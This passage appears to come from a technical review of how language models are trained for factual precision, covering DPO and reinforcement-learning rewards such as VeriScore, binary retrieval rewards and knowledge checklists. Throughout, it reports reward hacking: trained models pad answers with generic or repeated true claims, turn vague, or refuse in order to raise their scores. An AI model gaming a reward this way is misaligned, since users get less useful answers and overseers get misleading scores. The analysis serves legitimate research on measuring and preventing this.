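A sample answer in the paper about what a hei-tiki is seems to show this result. The answer from before training included the claims that this Māori pendant is carved from greenstone and that women traditionally wore it, both of which the reference text confirms. The answer from after training includes neither. It refers to Māori cultural heritage in the introduction, a numbered point and the summary, and ends with the hope that this helps. Gu and colleagues include the sample to show that errors became rarer, but it is also the clearest example in these papers of generic and repeated statements replacing specific ones.

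Their only check on quality was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. It fell from 44.2 to 34.9, which they take as a sign that quality had improved. But formulaic text is predictable too, so blander answers could produce the same fall.

### Preferring the shortest answer

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) rank answers without checking any facts. The model answers each question 30 times, and software groups similar sentences from all the answers. A sentence earns a point if its group contains at least two sentences and loses a point if it stands alone. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred one.

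Trivial sentences score well under this rule, as they did under Mohri and Hashimoto's confidence score. As described, the rule doesn't require the matching sentence to come from a different answer, so an answer would gain two points for stating a made-up claim twice, instead of losing one point for stating it once.

The researchers compared this ranking with simpler ones on biographies written by Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The counts of correct and incorrect claims are estimates based on the averages.

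| What the training preferred | Precision | Claims per answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 42.9% | 85.3 | 37 | 49 |
| Most consistent answer | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |
| The same, without the penalty for lone sentences | 46.9% | 99.7 | 47 | 53 |
| Longest answer | 41.3% | 97.6 | 40 | 57 |
| Shortest answer | 42.8% | 10.6 | 5 | 6 |

Training the model to prefer the shortest answer removed 88% of the claims but didn't change precision, so the model evidently didn't learn from length alone which claims to drop. The gain from consistency ranking therefore can't be just a side effect of shorter answers. However, if the researchers didn't turn off FActScore's penalty on short answers, the true precision of the shortest answers would be higher than reported.

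Consistency ranking doesn't always shorten answers. With Llama 3 8B, biographies grew from 61 claims to 68, and precision rose from 55.9% to 58.0%, which means roughly five more correct claims and two more incorrect ones. The paper doesn't measure relevance or usefulness, so some of the added claims could be filler.

### Length-matched pairs

Chen and colleagues at Meta tried to keep answers from getting shorter by choosing preference pairs of similar length. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason in writing before answering. For each of about 3,000 questions, they sampled ten responses and kept the one with the highest VeriScore precision. They trained the model to imitate these responses through supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected answers.

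They then applied DPO with about 3,700 pairs from other questions. In each pair, the preferred answer's precision was more than ten points higher, and the two lengths differed by at most 10%. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original. The results are averages over six test sets:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
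| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After DPO as well | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported claims by over a quarter. After DPO, precision was 22.8 points above the original model's, and the number of supported claims was slightly higher. The original model made 22.1 unsupported claims per answer. The paper doesn't give this number for the two trained models, but the averages suggest roughly 13 after fine-tuning and 11 after DPO.

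The final model does better than the original on every claim count, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the original. Neither the written reasoning nor a loss of detail can explain this. The fine-tuned model also reasoned before answering and had lost far more detail, but it still won 51.0% of its comparisons.

The final model may have filled its answers with true but less relevant statements, a problem the same researchers found when they used claim scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. On the difficult questions of the test set Factory-Hard, the final model's supported claims more than doubled, from 7.8 to 16.4 per answer, but its win rate was the lowest of all, at 30.1%. The pattern did not hold on another set, FAVA, where the win rate was almost as low, at 33.7%, although supported claims fell from 30.7 to 26.6.

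GPT-4o may also have favored the original answers for specific details without detecting that they were false. Checking this would require human readers with access to the facts, which the study did not have. Length could also have played a part. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a model whose win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed, even under a version of the test designed to correct for length. That range is smaller than the drop here, but it comes from a different comparison.

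Matching lengths does not prevent a ranking from favouring safer content. Suppose the original Dahl biography, at 32 words, competes with this answer of 34:

> Ingrid Dahl is a Norwegian cellist. She is a classical musician who has played with an orchestra in Oslo. Over the course of her career she has performed and recorded music for the cello.

The pair meets the length condition. The new answer makes six claims, all supported, so it wins by 100% to 75%. The original also has six supported claims, so counting them would not reveal that the new answer has lost the orchestra's name, every date and the prize.

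Matching the training pairs by length also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will keep to the same length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the preferences DPO learns may correlate only weakly with length on the training pairs but substantially on the trained model's own answers.

### Which studies checked usefulness

| Study | Reported amount of content | Check on relevance or usefulness |
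|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | correct and incorrect claims | relevance, on medical answers only |
| Yuan and colleagues | correct and incorrect claims | none |
| Lin and colleagues | correct and incorrect claims, length | win rate on general instructions |
| Gu and colleagues | correct and incorrect claims | none beyond perplexity |
| Chen and colleagues, consistency ranking | total claims | none |
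| Chen and colleagues, length-matched pairs | supported claims | win rate on the test questions |

Lin and colleagues measured their win rate on general instructions, most of which didn't call for facts, so a model could do well there even as its factual answers became less informative. The group at Meta measured theirs on the kind of answers whose claims they counted, so their low win rate is more relevant to padding.

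None of the six studies counted trivial or repeated claims separately. An easy first step would be to run a filter such as Core on answers from before and after training. Labelling the vital claims would show whether the added claims help answer the question.

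## Reinforcement learning with claim scores as the reward

When factual precision is the reward, a model learns to make more true claims and fewer false ones, but some of the new true claims don't answer the question. In the main experiment, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Adding a bonus for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Other groups have built rewards that remove much of the gain from padding, but most of these increase the incentive to give short or vague answers.

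### Scoring answers during training

In the preference experiments, researchers scored a batch of answers once and trained on the resulting pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as training changes it, so it can find ways to raise the score that none of its earlier answers used.

Chen and colleagues at Meta started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that they had used for preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the four, and less likely if it was below. Padding therefore affects the training only when the four answers contain different amounts of it.

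The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow to compute rewards in reinforcement learning. Running its steps in parallel brought the time below five seconds.

### A reward with three terms

If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, its reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J.$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second is a bonus for detail. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. During training, the judge was the original Llama, which wrote an answer to the question and then chose between the two.

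Suppose an answer has 20 supported claims out of 40, and the model adds 20 generic truths.

| Term | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20/41 = 0.488 | 40/61 = 0.656 | 0.168 |
| Detail, with λ = 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Winning the comparison, with μ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Padding would still raise the reward by 0.075 even if it turned a certain win into a certain loss. Nearly all of the gain comes from the precision term, so setting $\lambda$ to zero would not remove the incentive to pad.

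The incentive to add generic truths weakens as the answer improves. With 29 supported claims out of 40, about what the model achieved after training, 20 generic truths add 0.096 to the precision term, slightly less than the reward lost by losing a comparison. But a few generic sentences will rarely turn a certain win into a certain loss. If they lower the chance of winning by 17 percentage points, the expected loss in reward is 0.017, which three generic truths are enough to offset.

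### Reciting immigration law

Early in the project, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead.

The answer scored well on both precision and detail. It also stated how little the model knew, so a score that rewarded honest hedging would not have penalized it either. The researchers describe an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Such a model would be useless despite its excellent precision and detail.

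### What each term changed

The researchers trained separate models with different parts of the reward. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the original model, and the results are averages over six test sets.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
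| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision, the second-highest number of supported claims and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question, had inflated both its precision and its number of supported claims.

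The claim counts support the same conclusion. This model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. About 95% of the additional claims were therefore accurate, compared with about 75% of the other model's claims. When models add specific details, those details are rarely that accurate. In GPT-4o's biographies, for example, the extra text in longer versions was less accurate than the rest.

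With the relevance term in place, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the added claims were therefore supported, close to the 73% in the shorter answers, so they look more like ordinary detail than generic filler. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the lower win rate of 45.7% as a return of reward hacking.

The detail term had a surprisingly large effect given how little it adds to the reward. At $\lambda=0.01$ and 30 supported claims, one more supported claim adds 0.0003 to the reward through the detail term and about 0.006 through the precision term. Some of the difference between the first two trained models may therefore be chance variation between training runs, since the paper reports only one result for each reward. The direction of the effect is probably real, because giving detail more weight also raised the number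 of supported claims and lowered the win rate when the reward included the relevance term.

### Precision alone didn't shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues' table doesn't support their warning that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Under the precision reward, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The fine-tuned model from which this training started made only 17.5 supported claims.

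The 1 in the denominator may explain part of the difference. An answer whose only claim is correct gets a precision term of 0.5, while one with ten claims, all correct, gets 0.91, and one with forty gets 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that this rewards the model for making more claims even without the detail term. The warning may describe earlier experiments with an unmodified precision score.

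The correction is small beyond ten claims, though, so it can't fully explain answers with forty. Another reason is that every true claim added to an answer with errors raises its precision.

### How the relevance bonus works, and where it should fail

With a bonus of only 0.1, the win rate was 11 points higher than with training on precision alone. One likely reason is that a relevant true statement adds exactly as much to the precision term as a generic one, so a small bonus is enough to favour the relevant one when the model has both available. If the model knows almost nothing about the subject, as with Leon Wildes, it has only generic true statements available, and the bonus does less to prevent padding.

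The results partly fit this explanation. On Factory-Hard, where only 22.2% of the original model's claims were supported, the reward for precision and relevance raised the number of supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, by far the largest relative increase. Factory-Hard was also the only test set where the trained model's win rate stayed below 50%, at 47.1%. But the original model was almost as inaccurate on biographies, where the trained model won 59.8% of comparisons.

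Judging the whole answer also allows some padding. Once an answer is clearly better than the original model's, further generic sentences carry no penalty unless they change the verdict. The paper's sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, written by the model trained with the relevance bonus, gives both the founding year and the address twice. It also says that the hospital offers "a broad spectrum of medical specialties" and that, like many healthcare facilities, it played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic.

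The original model's answer to the same question would be worse for most readers than the repetitive one, because it listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital and made up the number of emergency visits.

### What the win rate measures

All of these scores come from models. The researchers did not have people check the answers, citing the cost, and they trained only one model. They did use different models for training and for the final scores, which makes it less likely that the gains depend on the quirks of one checker or judge. Llama 3.3 70B checked claims during training, while VeriScore's own models checked them in the evaluation, where GPT-4o also replaced the original Llama as judge.

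The win rate is still a doubtful measure of usefulness, because the judge can miss errors. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, an ordinary model of the same size. On Factory-Hard, both made about nine supported claims per answer, but QwQ made many more unsupported ones, so its precision was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time.

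A model might therefore lose comparisons just because it stops inventing details. But this can't explain the gap between 36.9% and 54.4% in the reward experiments, because those two models made almost the same number of unsupported claims. The generic statements are a better explanation. The higher figure may also reflect things other than relevance, such as tone and layout, since that model was directly rewarded for answers that a judge liked.

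### A shorter reproduction

In 2026, Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Meta's reward, but for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. They also updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. They accidentally left the relevance term out of their first run and then repeated the training with it, so comparing the two runs directly tests the repair.

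Adding the relevance term to the reward made no measurable difference. On 246 general instructions, the model trained without the term made 18.2 supported claims per answer, of which 13.4 were relevant to the prompt. The model trained with it made 17.7, of which 13.3 were relevant. The judge preferred the trained model's answers about a third of the time, which contributed only 0.03 to the average reward.

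This is weak evidence about full training. The average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72 in 400 steps, so the model had barely begun to exploit the precision term, and the relevance term had little to correct. Precision rose by 1 to 3 points, far less than the roughly 20 points Chen and colleagues reported on comparable test sets, and the number of supported claims fell.

The paper also plots individual biographies and finds that the reward rises with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. That is almost bound to happen, because these claims count as supported. The plot confirms that padding earns a higher reward, but it doesn't show that training increases padding. Irrelevant claims were already common before training. On general instructions, they made up a fifth of the original model's supported claims and a quarter of the trained model's. On biographies, the share was about the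 same for both models.

### Paying only for answers without a contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced claim counting with a single score for the whole answer, rather than adding a term against irrelevant claims. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a checking model detects no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web passages, and 0 if it detects one. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to the original.

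If the claims are independent and claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of escaping contradiction, the expected reward is

$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_T.$$

When the reward is the product of each claim's probability of being true, a trivial truth multiplies it by 1, so padding doesn't raise the reward. Any claim that might be wrong lowers it. Ten claims that are each 98% likely to be true give 0.82, and forty give 0.45. The reward therefore favours making fewer claims, and writing "in the 1970s" rather than a specific year that might be wrong.

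The penalty works against this. In theory, the best possible trained model gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the original model and $r(y)$ its reward. Two answers without contradictions get the same factor, so the detailed one stays as likely relative to the vague one as it was before training. With precision as the reward, an answer scoring 100% would gain on one scoring 95% by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$, which is $e^{50}$ at $\beta=0.001$. A binary reward thus preserves the original model's taste for detail among its error-free answers. But if the original model's error-free answers about an obscure cellist were nearly all short, the trained model's will be short too.

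The researchers trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on prompts from real conversations. For comparison, they trained the same models with VeriScore's precision as the reward. These are the results for the larger model:

| Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims, biographies | Incorrect claims, other subjects | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
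| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

The binary reward left the model's win rate almost unchanged on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general instructions with those of a reference model. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the VeriScore-trained model exploited its reward by adding irrelevant facts and by replacing informative details with high-level, trivially true statements. They illustrate this with sample answers but don't measure how common such claims are. As described, their VeriScore reward has no relevance term, so they compared the binary reward with the precision-only version of Meta's reward, which also lost in Meta's own test. Their result doesn't show that the binary reward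 beats the version with the relevance bonus.

The gap between 42.2% and 53.9% is also harder to interpret because of the rule for stopping training. The researchers say they stopped when a model's score fell by more than 10% on any test of general ability. The VeriScore-trained model's win rate fell by 23%, so they either didn't apply the rule to it or noticed the drop late. With the smaller model, the same reward lowered the win rate only from 41.7% to 38.4%.

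*Only Say What You Know*, in which Luo and colleagues introduced Calibration-Aware Generation, includes an independent comparison of the two rewards. For each of four models, average F1@K over five test sets differed by less than a point between the two rewards. Neither reward changed the original score of the two smaller Qwen3 models by more than a point, while Llama 3.1 8B gained more than six points with either. Padding can raise F1@K, so this comparison can't show which reward produces less of it.

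### What the binary reward leaves open

The main weakness of the binary reward is that it can lead to short answers, and Chen, Asai and colleagues tested for this. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The test probably used the smaller model, because the larger one had kept its win rate with $\beta$ at 0.001. The right setting evidently varies from model to model.

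The reward also does not penalise inventions that no retrieved passage contradicts. If the model writes that Ingrid Dahl studied in Vienna and the passages don't mention her education, the claim passes. The models seem not to have exploited this much in the biographies, since unsupported claims, which the evaluation counted as incorrect, became far rarer. The training passages came from a web search for each prompt and may have contradicted most of what the models invented.

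Judging the answer as a whole prevents padding, rather than checking for contradictions. The researchers also tried a reward equal to the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model again learned to add correct but less relevant statements, because each safe claim raises that share.

Whether this training makes claims vaguer remains untested. The number of correct claims on biographies barely changed, but "joined an orchestra in the 1970s" and "joined the Oslo Philharmonic in 1976" each count as one claim, so the count would not reveal a loss of detail. Goren and colleagues' information score could measure the difference.

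### An extra penalty for thin answers

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for short and long answers in one training run. A long answer gets 1 if a reference text supports all of its claims and 0 otherwise. A judge then subtracts up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for low information density. The density penalty is 0.2 for an answer that covers the question and adds nothing, 0.1 for one with some relevant extra information, and 0 for one rich in information.

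The density penalty is too weak when the extra detail is risky. A bare answer with ten claims, each 98% likely to be correct, has an expected reward of $0.82-0.2=0.62$. A detailed answer with 40 such claims has an expected reward of 0.45. The detailed answer scores higher only when each claim is much less likely to be wrong. At 99.5% per claim, the detailed answer scores 0.82 and the bare one 0.75.

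The trained models did write less. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were correct.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a document | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
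| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

Qwen3-4B's biographies improved on every measure. In the other cases, the models made fewer correct claims after training. On questions about a supplied document, the number of correct claims fell by about half or more, although most of the models' claims there had already been correct. This training had no penalty for moving away from the original model, which may be why it removed more detail than the binary reward did, but the models, data and tests also differed.

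The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of biography requests, and the paper counts an answer without claims as fully correct. The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but refusals may account for well over half of the 44.2%.

Wang and colleagues call the short answers reward hacking and tried two other remedies in place of the density penalty. One gave a bonus when a judge rated the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. It didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the original answers for their errors. The other scored the number of claims relative to the original answer, up to a maximum of 1. It made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

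Counting claims this way also brings back the incentive to pad. The judge's density penalty should resist padding better, since it is based on relevant information. The paper doesn't test how either remedy affects trivial or repeated claims.

The researchers also tried rewarding the share of supported claims instead of requiring every claim to be supported. This reward did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims and about as well on whole answers. They didn't compare the two rewards on relevance or usefulness, where the share-based one would probably do worse.

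### A checklist of what the model knows

Refusals and thin answers both leave out facts that a model could have given. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Baidu, adds a reward for stating them. Before training, the original model answers each question eight times. Software extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and removes duplicates and unimportant items. This leaves a checklist of about eleven facts per question that the model has shown it can state.

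The reward has three factual parts:

- recall, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly
- checklist precision, the share correct among the checklist facts that the answer addresses
- truthfulness, the average score that a small model, trained to recognise true claims without searching, gives to all the claims in the answer

The best-performing weights were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The full reward also includes a general quality score, a format check, and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens (word pieces).

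Repeated statements and truths that aren't on the checklist don't raise recall, but the truthfulness term is an average over all claims, so padding can raise it just as it raises precision. Suppose an answer has 30 claims with an average score of 0.85, the level at the start of training. Adding 15 generic truths that score 0.99 raises the average to 0.90 and the reward by 0.023. Stating one more checklist fact raises recall by one eleventh and the reward also by 0.023. One useful fact therefore raises the reward as much as 15 generic ones, which is far better than precision alone, where a useful fact counts the same as a generic one. The length penalty also limits padding, but only in answers that are already long.

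The researchers varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is the capped count used in F1@K, with $K=64$. GPT-4.1 compared answers with those of the original model.

| Reward | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard precision | Factory-Hard recall | Factory-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 61.4% | – | 30.2% | 23.9% | – |
| Checklist only | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 24.3% | 81.5% |
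| Combined | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 24.3% | 15.3% |

The combined reward improved both precision and recall. Training on truthfulness alone reproduced Meta's pattern of higher precision, no fewer supported claims and a low win rate. The paper attributes this to excessive caution. That explanation fits another test set, where recall fell from 66% to 37%, but not these two, where recall rose slightly. Generic claims could explain the result, but the researchers didn't check for them.

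The judge may also have preferred answers with more errors. On Factory-Hard, the model trained only on the checklist had lower precision than the original and almost the same recall, yet it won 81.5% of comparisons. As with QwQ, making more false claims did not lower the win rate.

The Baidu group also trained a model on FActScore, with and without a bonus for the number of claims. On LongFact, adding the bonus raised the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%, the opposite of the detail bonus's effect at Meta. Baidu started from a different model, which gave relatively few facts, and asked the judge to consider comprehensiveness. A bonus for quantity can evidently improve answers that contain too few facts, but win rates aren't a reliable way to detect when the bonus starts to produce filler.

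The paper does not directly test for padding, for example by counting irrelevant or repeated claims before and after training. Its checklist is also limited to facts that the original model already states. For a subject like Leon Wildes, the checklist might contain only a few general facts about the law.

### Other rewards from 2026

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed cost for every claim. If $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward for a list of $N$ claims is

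$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

provided that the output meets certain conditions, and −1 otherwise. The paper describes the cost $\epsilon$ as a guard against an excessive number of low-quality claims, which should leave only those that are accurate and necessary.

The formula achieves only the first of these aims. A claim with probability $q$ of being correct adds $q-\epsilon$ on average, so subtracting $\epsilon$ discourages wild guesses. A trivial truth adds $1-\epsilon$, the most that any claim can add. With $\epsilon=0.3$, ten of them would raise the reward by 7. Precision cannot exceed 1, but this sum grows with every safe claim, so it encourages padding more strongly than precision does unless the other conditions limit the length.

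When a model answers from supplied documents, it can copy sentences from them, which is an even easier way to write safe sentences. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines rewards based on the share of sentences that the supplied passages support. It argues that only non-vacuous sentences the model wrote itself show whether it can support what it writes. In tests with four models and five document collections, between 2% and 40% of such sentences were unsupported before training. The paper reports this error rate alongside the number of such sentences per answer that were supported, because that number falls if a model merely writes less. Both figures would also be informative for answers written from memory, with trivial and generic claims excluded.

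### Checking relevance claim by claim

A relevance check on each claim would directly remove the credit for generic truths, instead of relying on a judge to notice them. Amatya and colleagues recommend studying rewards that credit only relevant, supported claims. There are two ways to build such a reward, and the earlier example can illustrate both. In that example, an answer has 20 supported claims out of 40, and the model adds 20 generic truths.

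| Treatment of the generic truths | Precision term before | Precision term after |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as supported | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Left out of both counts | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Counted as claims but not as supported | 0.49 | 0.33 |

A reward can leave irrelevant claims out of the score, so that padding doesn't raise it, or count them as failures, so that padding lowers it. The second option needs a reliable relevance check, which may not exist yet. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two people labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, the model's relevance labels were right for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Counting every removed claim as a failure would penalize a lot of relevant detail, and the trained model would learn to omit it. Excluding removed claims from both the supported count and the total does less damage when the relevance label is wrong.

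Neither version stops repetition, because a paraphrase of a relevant fact is also relevant. A filter such as Core could remove paraphrases before the count, but none of these groups used one in training.
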